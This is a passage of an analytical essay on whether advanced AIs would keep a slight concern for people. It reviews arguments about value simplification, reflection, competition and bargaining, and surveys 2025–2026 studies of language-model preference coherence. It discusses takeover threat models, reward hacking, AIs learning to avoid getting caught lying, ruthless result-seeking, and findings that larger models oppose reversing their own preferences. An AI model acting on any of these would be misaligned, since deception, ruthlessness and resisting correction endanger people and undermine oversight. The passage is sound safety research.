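Byrnes's 2025 essay argues that a superintelligence could have preferences about more than final outcomes, but it also reports an argument that such an AI would lose its other preferences. On this view, the AI will think over both kinds and keep only the ones about final outcomes. This is an argument about selection, but among the preferences of a single agent. Byrnes thinks it is probably wrong or at least overstated. He complains that some people talk about "optimization pressure" as though it came from outside the AI, when the AI does the optimizing itself and has no obvious reason to optimize away something it wants.

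A commenter extended the worry about delegation to an AI's successors. If an AI objects only to committing murder itself, it has no direct reason to build the same objection into a more advanced successor, because the successor's murders won't be its own. An AI that wants more people to be alive does have a reason to pass that goal on. Rewriting itself is much like building a successor, so an AI could also lose the objection that way.

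For example, suppose an AI would give up 100 paperclips to avoid telling a lie. It can build an honest successor that will make 1,000 paperclips, or a dishonest one that will tell three lies and make 1,050. If it minds only its own lies, it builds the dishonest successor. If it minds lies no matter who tells them, the dishonest successor is worth 1,050 − 300 = 750 paperclips to it, so it builds the honest one.

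Byrnes replied that people who want to be good friends don't think this way. Someone who builds a robot to murder you has been a bad friend, even if they never touched the weapon. An AI with a similar sense of responsibility would hold itself partly responsible for its successor's lies. In the example, it would choose the honest successor if it held itself more than one-sixth responsible for a successor's lies. Byrnes wasn't sure that this idea of responsibility would survive close examination.

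The commenter's argument seems sound for preferences that really are about the AI's own conduct. It doesn't apply to *wH*, which is about how people fare, not who helps them. But losing the preferences about conduct could still be bad for people. An AI with a slight concern for human welfare and strong scruples about violence might pass on only the slight concern, even though it was mainly the scruples that had kept people safe.

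### Values that become simpler

In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent's values might become simpler as it learns. The agent comes to see its old values as examples of a single, broader one, much as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of Einstein's theory of relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about welfare, which covers many of those intuitions but requires them to override others.

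Ngo thinks this is the most plausible way for an AI to acquire an ambitious goal that would lead it to take over. Training might give an AI a mixture of values, such as obedience, curiosity and a habit of stockpiling resources. The AI might then decide that curiosity and stockpiling are both examples of gaining power over the world. But an AI that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs might settle on benevolence toward all agents, which could strengthen its concern for people.

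Ngo suggests that an agent with a strong preference for simplicity might discard its concern for people once it has simplified its other values. Suppose an AI has ten values, each of which takes ten lines to describe, and it replaces nine of them with a single value that takes 15 lines. Its concern for people, the tenth, goes from a tenth of the whole description to two-fifths. But dropping the concern saves ten lines both before and after the replacement. The agent has more reason to drop it afterward only if it cares about each value's share of the description, and nobody has shown that AIs would.

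Training might also remove parts that a model seldom uses. Ngo mentions this as a reason for hope, since an AI that was hiding a bad goal might lose it if the goal rarely affected its actions. But a small concern for people might disappear in the same way if it rarely made a difference in training.

Ngo questions whether an AI would simplify its values to an extreme. An agent has to balance simplicity against what he calls conservatism, a wish to keep its existing values, which is close to Omohundro's goal preservation. An AI anywhere near as conservative as people would hesitate to replace everything it cared about with tiny paperclips. He expects early advanced AIs to be more conservative than people, because they can store more information and so have less need to simplify. How simple a value is also depends on the concepts an agent already has. To an AI that knows a lot about the world,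 "human flourishing" might be nearly as simple as "power".

The evidence from people is mixed. Many people try to unify their moral views, but as Ngo notes, hardly anyone feels a need to unify their tastes in food. One commenter suspected that many self-described utilitarians haven't changed their other values, and have only a verbal theory that continually conflicts with those values.

An AI can also find a simpler description of its goal without changing the goal. Suppose it has a long list of numbers it may choose and notices that the list contains exactly the even numbers. It can now state its goal in two words, but it still wants the same thing. Another commenter asked why an agent with two conflicting values would need a general rule, when it could follow whichever feels stronger at the time. That habit could lead it to trade one value against the other at inconsistent rates, but an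 agent can fix those rates and still have both values, so the need for coherence doesn't explain why values would merge.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, expects a more complete change. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his reply to Amodei's essay, he agrees that current AIs are best understood as psychologically complex. But he thinks this complexity is a way of coping with limitations, and will disappear as the limitations do. He says the same thing happens in people who become advanced enough in a field.

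Mowshowitz's claim may be right about methods. Good chess players do lose the superstitions and pet moves they had as beginners. But the rules of chess define winning, so players don't need to revise that goal as they improve. It is harder to see why someone who became a much better parent would want fewer things for their children. An agent with few resources may have to neglect its minor goals, but with more resources it can pursue them too. Mowshowitz needs a separate reason to think that greater ability changes what an agent wants.

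### What kindness turns out to mean

In the discussion that followed Christiano's exchange with Soares, another participant accepted that an AI of roughly human ability might be slightly kind to existing weak agents, but expected it to lose this kindness as it reflected on it. The AI would have to decide what counts as an agent or a preference, and why agents that already exist should matter more than others it could create. Its answers might lead it to care about idealized beings that resemble people only loosely, and to feel no more cruel for replacing us than we feel for neglecting the gods of ancient religions.

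This argument depends partly on simplicity, since the AI replaces confused concepts with ones that describe the world better, but mostly on how unpredictable such revisions are. The participant thought that even humans might reach very different conclusions from one another. The argument doesn't involve traders or rivals.

Christiano thought this was a claim about people as well as AIs. If kindness doesn't survive reflection, humans who thought long enough would also stop caring about existing creatures, and he didn't believe they would give up 99% of their kindness. Someone else expected most people would still want to preserve anyone who preferred to go on living. They added that agents might make binding promises before they finished reflecting, so their earlier preferences could have a lasting effect.

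The comparison with gods also has a weakness. People stopped making sacrifices to gods largely because they stopped believing in them, and an AI that studied humans closely wouldn't discover that humans don't exist. It might conclude that our preferences are less definite than we suppose. But an agent that isn't sure exactly what someone wants can still be fairly sure that they don't want to die.

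Another reply was that an agent won't put itself through a process if it can foresee that the result would horrify it. An AI with any kindness at the start would try to steer its reflection toward something recognizably kind. This is goal preservation again, and it works if the AI can foresee where its reflection will lead, which is harder over a long series of revisions that each look harmless. Suppose an AI revises its idea of kindness 20 times, and each revision has an independent 5% chance of leaving existing people out. The chance that they are still included at the end is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the risk is 0.1% each time, the chance is 98%. We have no good way to estimate this risk, but an AI that cared about people could lower it by checking each revision against cases it was sure of, such as whether killing everyone would be kind.

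### Competition among AIs

Even if no AI ever changed its mind, those that cared about people might lose out to those that didn't. One commenter expects a large population of AIs that build further AIs and compete for resources. Those best at seizing resources, and at building successors that do the same, would come to dominate. The commenter thinks very slight concerns are especially likely to disappear gradually.

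We can check this argument about selection with a simple model. Suppose two AIs start with equal resources and grow by reinvesting them. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a constant share *s* on people, so it grows at 1 − *s* times its rival's rate. When the rival has multiplied its resources by *G*, which we set at an enormous 10³⁰, the AI that spends on people has *G*<sup>−*s*</sup> times as much as the rival.

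| Share spent on people | Caring AI's resources compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 93% |
| One billionth | 99.99999% |

In this model, selection hardly affects the slightest concerns, as Christiano expected. A generous AI is the one that falls far behind.

The result changes if caring about people delays an AI's early growth. Suppose resources double every month, and the caring AI waits a month to avoid making the Earth unlivable. From then on it has half its rival's resources, however little it spends on people afterward. If the rival can use that lead to destroy the caring AI, the concern disappears too. Selection also doesn't favor a very slight concern, so if AIs made errors when copying their goals, competition wouldn't correct the errors that removed it.

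The same commenter pointed out two ways AIs might escape this. A patient AI could act exactly like its ruthless rivals until the race was over and spend resources on people afterward, although this would be too late for anyone who died during the race. AIs might also agree to stop competing before they wore each other down. Byrnes doubts there will be much of a contest, because he expects a single AI to get far enough ahead to prevent any others. That AI wouldn't need to care only about final outcomes to do this. He notes that the mathematician John von Neumann had ordinary human motives, but a million sped-up copies of him working together could probably keep any rival from appearing.

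### Bargains that shift the weights

Competing agents could also pool their resources and build one machine to act for all of them. If they have the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem suggests that the machine should maximize a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch (2017) proved in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that fixed weights are no longer best when the agents' beliefs differ.

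In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to split the cake, which would give each of them 20. But if the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each of them expects

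0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27.

Alice and Bob both prefer this to splitting the cake, and Critch shows that no robot with fixed weights would do it. In effect, the two have made a bet, which the robot settles.

The theorem applies to any arrangement that can't be changed to benefit both parties, with each judging by their own beliefs. Under such an arrangement, the machine uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party. It also multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the machine has since observed, so the party that predicted better gains influence. If the parties have the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

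This could shrink a concern for people. Suppose one party wants paperclips, the other wants people to live well, and they start with equal weights. Every day the machine observes whether a certain price rises. The first party puts the chance of a rise at 60% each day, and the second puts it at 50%. If the price in fact rises on 60% of days, then after *n* days the ratio of the second party's weight to the first's is

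(0.5 / (0.6<sup>0.6</sup> × 0.4<sup>0.4</sup>))<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Days | Weight on people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 12% |
| 300 | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 billionths |

The people's party has lost nearly all its influence in less than three years, though its forecasts were only slightly worse and were about something unrelated to human welfare. How this affects people depends on the shape of the terms. With the logarithmic utility function from earlier, people would get a share equal to their weight. If they needed only Earth's sunlight, which is about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's output, a weight of 1.8 billionths would still be enough to spare it. After another hundred days like these, their weight would be too small.

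The bet could just as easily have gone the other way and made the machine care more about people. Critch also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If the party that cares about people noticed its poor forecasting record and adopted the other party's forecasts before they built the machine, its weight wouldn't shrink. An AI with only one set of beliefs has no other party to bet against, so the result doesn't imply that its minor concerns will fade as it learns.

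Critch's argument is the closest of these to a coherence theorem, because parties who insist on fixed weights miss a deal that both would prefer. The machine stays coherent as its priorities shift. It acts like a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in and would want paperclips in one and human welfare in the other.

### Training for results

Byrnes has since argued that the main danger comes from how developers will make AIs more capable. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue from February 2026, he predicts that a superintelligence will lie, steal and kill whenever that serves its goals, unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He doesn't think the language models of early 2026 were like this.

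Byrnes starts by asking how an AI could achieve something very difficult, such as running an innovative company for years. Almost any random series of actions would fail, so something must explain how the AI finds the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The AI might imitate people, or it might want certain results and search for actions that produce them. He claims that language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, because developers first train them to predict human writing. Since most people aren't ruthless, he doesn't expect imitation to make an AI ruthless. But he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. A superintelligence would have to search for actions that produce the results it wants, whether developers built it out of a language model or invented a new kind of AI.

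An AI that searches for ways to get a result will use any method that works. If its goal is for people to be happy, it may find that drugging them by force is the surest way. If developers penalize lying, the AI may learn to avoid getting caught. Byrnes's evidence comes mostly from reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for what it achieves. Programmers who used it in the 2010s often found that their programs earned the reward in ways nobody had intended.

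If this argument is right, training for results would produce either no slight concern for people or a distorted one. It doesn't imply that an AI that already had such a concern would decide to drop it. Another commenter on Byrnes's earlier essay raised a related problem and argued that if developers give an AI fixed rules and then keep training it to get results, every round of training rewards it for finding ways around the rules.

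Humans are a counterexample, since they invented science and industry by pursuing results, yet most of them care about others. Byrnes attributes this care to social instincts that evolution gave us. He hopes programmers can give AIs something similar, but says nobody yet knows how.

A commenter on the dialogue thought Byrnes had overlooked a more promising possibility. An AI that first learned to imitate people and was then trained with reinforcement learning might learn to pursue results while keeping humanlike goals. Developers were already training models this way, with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning. In 2025, Byrnes had written that imitation might stop being the main source of language models' abilities, and that we should worry more about them if it did.

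Byrnes answered the commenter with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a simulated world, and the box is opened after the equivalent of thousands of years. For the models to have made as much progress as human civilization, some process must have selected which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks this could work only by keeping the ideas that get results. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from human writing would matter less, until almost none of it was left. The commenter replied that humans in the box would also test their ideas by results, and would still have their social instincts when it was opened.

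Byrnes's reply is more convincing about knowledge than about goals. To keep the ideas that work, the AIs need a standard for what counts as working. If they choose the standard themselves and already care about people, they have the reason Omohundro gave to include human welfare in it, and a better theory of physics wouldn't change that. If developers choose the standard and reward only making paperclips, the concern for people has to last through training without being reinforced.

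## Are today's AI models coherent, and are they single-minded?

Byrnes's prediction is about AIs that nobody has built yet, but researchers can already study the choices that current language models make. They can check whether a model's preferences are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. How many things the model values is a separate question, which researchers have studied much less.

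### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the best-known test of consistency. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders, because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

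Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², and the probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

Φ((*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0, and both have a variance of ½, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The test is whether the fitted function also predicts choices that the researchers left out when fitting it.

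It did this better for larger models. The chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models. A model that chose at random between the outcomes in each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues then worked out exchange rates between lives. For each country, they fitted a curve

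*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives, and looked for numbers of lives in two countries that had the same utility. They concluded that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

The logarithm can turn a modest preference for one country into a large exchange rate. If two countries have the same *a*, ten lives are worth only 2.3*a* more than one life, so a preference of that size produces a rate of ten to one. Even if we accept the rate, a model that trades ten Americans for one Japanese person is unfair but doesn't have a single goal, because it still gives American lives a positive weight.

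### What happens when models can decline to choose

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with a five-point scale that included a neutral answer. GPT-4o then valued lives equally regardless of nationality, but the differences returned when the neutral answer wasn't available.

Mazeika and colleagues had dealt with part of this problem. They found that a model with no preference often answers "A" every time, or "B" every time, regardless of the order of the options. Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, and it made the utility functions fit much better. But the differences between countries remained after averaging and disappeared only when GPT-4o could say it was neutral. Perhaps it had slight preferences that showed only when it was forced to choose, or perhaps training had taught it to claim to value the countries equally.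 Either way, the forced choices are weak evidence that it would sacrifice ten people for one.

Many other models avoid choosing if they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they gave one of these answers 48% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. "Equal preference" is indifference, which the axioms allow, but "depends" could mean that the question leaves out something important or that the model has a gap in its preferences, like the owner of the egg and the wedding album. A forced choice hides such gaps, so it can't show whether a model satisfies completeness.

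In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models were asked to choose between two patients who differed only in how much they were to blame. When a third option, "decide randomly", was available, the models picked it in 79% of trials. When that option was labelled "decline to choose" instead, they still picked it in 59% of trials.

Under expected utility theory, tossing a coin to decide which of two patients to treat is worth the average of treating one and treating the other, so it can't be worth more than both. A model that strictly prefers the toss therefore violates the independence axiom, unless it counts the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome. Many people would choose the coin because it is fair.

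### Stricter tests

A utility function is easy to fit to a fixed list of choices. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences remain consistent when the options change. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used a language model to write seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. For example, the versions might range from a treaty that most countries ignore to one that all countries obey. The model being tested then chose 20 times between each version and each of 30 other statements. A consistent model should choose a more attractive version at least as often as a less attractive one.

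Across 16 model setups, the win rate rose or stayed level through all seven versions only 59.5% of the time. The models weren't confused about which versions were better, since they picked the better of two versions 97% of the time when they compared them directly. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found, but letting a model reason before answering helped all three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

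| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This test is stricter than a money pump in one respect. A model fails if it chooses the worse version over some statement 90% of the time and the better version only 70% of the time, even though it usually prefers both versions to the statement. To exploit the model, a trader needs a full reversal, in which the model prefers the worse version to the statement but the statement to the better version. Because the model also prefers the better version to the worse one, these preferences form a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues report that models mostly chose decisively, so some of the failures probably were full reversals.

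In another respect the test is lenient, because a model that ignores the improvements still passes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning. But its choices reliably followed the order of the versions in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest of any setup.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for cycles in moral judgments. They asked five models which of two wrongs was worse, using all 21 pairs of seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. They presented each pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model. They could read the probability that the model gave to each answer, so they didn't need to repeat the questions.

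Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking. A model that chose at random would produce a single ranking about once in 400 tries, so the models were far from random. But a model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets. Swapping the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 cases.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models suddenly had a consistent ranking. For three of these, the ranking matched none of the separate sets. A small example shows how averaging can do this:

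| | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Another set | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Each set contains a cycle, but the average ranks A first, B second and C last. *Utility Engineering* also averages over the order of the options, which may partly explain its low rate of cycles. A trader who always made offers in the same order would face the unaveraged choices. But Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off to read the probabilities, and the models might have done better with it on.

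Combining consistent rankings can also create cycles, as it did for the factory AI that preferred whichever design was better on two of three measures. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest that something similar happens inside a language model, which learned from millions of writers who disagreed with one another.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. They showed that a single ranking with ordinary random noise couldn't explain such patterns. A mixture of several rankings usually predicted new choices at least as well as a single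 ranking.

Some of the extra rankings reflect confusion about facts rather than different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, put Denver third among 50 cities by population in some of its rankings and forty-first in another. The mixture is also only an approximation, since Wasson and colleagues found that just 13 of their 60 sets could come from a mix of consistent rankings.

These experiments show that models have many inconsistencies that a trader might exploit, and that the number depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions and combine the answers. None of the experiments had a trader try to exploit a model and record how much the model lost.

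### Unpredictable is not the same as incoherent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherence" for something else. They wanted to know whether AI models make the same mistakes every time or fail unpredictably. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 12. Another answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half, so it is right on average. Statisticians call the gap between the average answer and the right one bias, and the spread of the answers around their own average variance. For squared errors,

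error = bias² + variance.

Both models have an error of 4, but the error is all bias for the model that always outputs 12 and all variance for the other. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

They measured this by running several models at least 30 times on each question or task. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and the tests covered science, general knowledge, software repairs and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was random.

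This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But the pattern also appeared when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question, even though both were about equally accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share in most cases, and averaging several answers also reduced it.

As Qwen3 models got larger, the random share of their error (error-incoherence) fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. This share can rise even as a model becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 3 to 0.1 and variance falls from 1 to 0.4, the model has improved on both measures, but its error-incoherence has risen from 25% to 80%.

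An agent can be unpredictable without violating any of the four axioms. Someone who likes onion and mushroom pizza equally can choose by coin toss every evening and still be coherent. The eater who pays three cents to go around the cycle does the same thing every time, so their behavior has no variance, but their preferences violate transitivity. An AI with a fixed goal, such as gaining power, might also vary its methods, trying bribery in one run and hacking in the next.

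Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results suggest that current models have trouble staying on course through long tasks, as they would have to in any plan to seize power. But they chose tasks with clear right answers, where they think developers had rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that systematic errors will dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing, and people who fear a takeover are mostly worried about that case.

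### How many things do models value?

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values that Claude expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations. They identified 3,307 values and arranged them in a hierarchy. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many kinds of conversation, while others depended on the subject. For example, Claude emphasized healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice and historical accuracy when discussing controversial events.

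The 3,307 values Claude expressed aren't necessarily separate goals. Clarity and accuracy could both be means to being helpful, and even an AI with one goal would talk about different things in different conversations. To count Claude's goals, we would need to know which of these values it would make sacrifices for even when they didn't serve another goal.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. The models preferred explaining concepts to giving ethical judgments, and scientific and technical work to real estate work. They avoided obscene questions and questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't like. They picked the shorter of two tasks more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

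The models' favorite questions were ones the researchers had designed to produce the kind of text models write when they can write anything. A single goal, such as writing whatever comes most easily, might explain many of these preferences, but it wouldn't obviously explain why models avoid unwelcome truths. Wang and colleagues think the way developers train models doesn't easily explain many of these preferences.

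Amodei's view that models are psychologically complicated also draws on research about personas, the characters that a model can adopt. In Ajayi and colleagues' summary of this work, theorists proposed that models learn many possible characters from human writing and play one of them in a conversation. Later experiments found that these characters correspond to stable patterns inside the model, which connect different parts of its behavior. A model might therefore contain many sets of values and act on only some of them at a time.

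Developers try to give a model one good character, but their training may affect its behavior only in some situations. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers took a model partway through its training and trained it on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The documents about bad behavior made the model behave worse in situations like the ones they described, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. The choice of documents made little difference on more realistic tests of chat and of longer tasks.

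Some training does carry over to situations unlike the ones trained on. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This nearly eliminated the models' own misbehavior in a test with fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but didn't help in separate audits.

If a model's values depend on context, it is harder to believe that one goal lies behind everything it does. This is only partly good news for people, because a model that cares about them in conversation might not care about them when it runs a factory.

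Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models want to keep their goals, by asking them to compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which some of their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversing their strongest preferences. The researchers note that this doesn't show models actively resist such changes. Wanting to keep its values also wouldn't make a model single-minded, because it could want to protect many of them.

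### Do models value fewer things as they become more consistent?

None of these studies shows that models value fewer things as they become more consistent, which a study would have to show to support inferring a single goal from coherence.

Wang and colleagues agree with Mazeika and colleagues that cycles become rarer as models become more capable. They also found that preferences become stronger, but a model can have strong preferences about many things. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility functions of larger models resemble one another more closely, though these models could all share the same hundred concerns.

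Chawla and colleagues come closest to the measurement we want, because they estimated how many rankings each model uses. Their measure is 1 if a model uses a single ranking and 2 if it uses two equally often.

| Google model | Rankings for moral dilemmas | Rankings for jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (older, smaller) | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B (newer, larger) | 1.0 | 3.1 |

The newer model is more unified about moral dilemmas and less unified about jokes. More importantly, one ranking can reflect many values. In the dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals, so its choices seem to depend on age, pregnancy, status and obedience to the law. It has one ranking in the same sense that the shopper with the apples, oranges and plums has one utility function.

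A better test would describe outcomes by their features, such as effects on people, animals, knowledge and the model's own resources, and estimate how much weight each model in a series gives to each feature. If more of the weights fell to zero as preference cycles became rarer, that would be evidence that coherence makes models single-minded. The test would also have to vary the amount of each feature, because an agent that values many things can still devote nearly all its resources to one of them.

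Consistency may also develop faster for some subjects than for others. In the study by Ajayi and colleagues, models with reasoning passed 89% of the tests about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. If a more capable AI showed the same pattern, its preferences about living things would be among those it had the least reason to change to avoid money pumps.

### From stated preferences to actions

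Most of these experiments rely on what models say they prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models will work for what they say they want. The utility functions they fitted to seven models' choices predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. If a model's work won a competition, a sponsor would supposedly fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in some country or adopting a policy. Other language models compared the work without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

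| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when someone urged them to, and worse when success would have led to something harmful. But offering them an outcome they ranked highly made almost no difference to their writing. So their preferences could be consistent and still give them little reason to try harder.

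Models' stated preferences predict some of their other behavior. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But somebody else set up these choices. To seek power, an AI would have to come up with the option itself and keep working toward it, perhaps after further training had changed what it wanted.

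These methods are also poorly suited to measuring a small concern for people. Suppose a model prefers a fall in global poverty to a kayak. A model that put a weight of only one billionth on human welfare would make the same choice if it didn't value kayaks at all. To measure the weight, researchers would have to offer the model whatever it wants most, in amounts that only an extremely powerful agent could have. They can describe such an offer to a model today, but Zhou and Ackerman's results give reason to doubt that its answer would predict its behavior if the offer were real.
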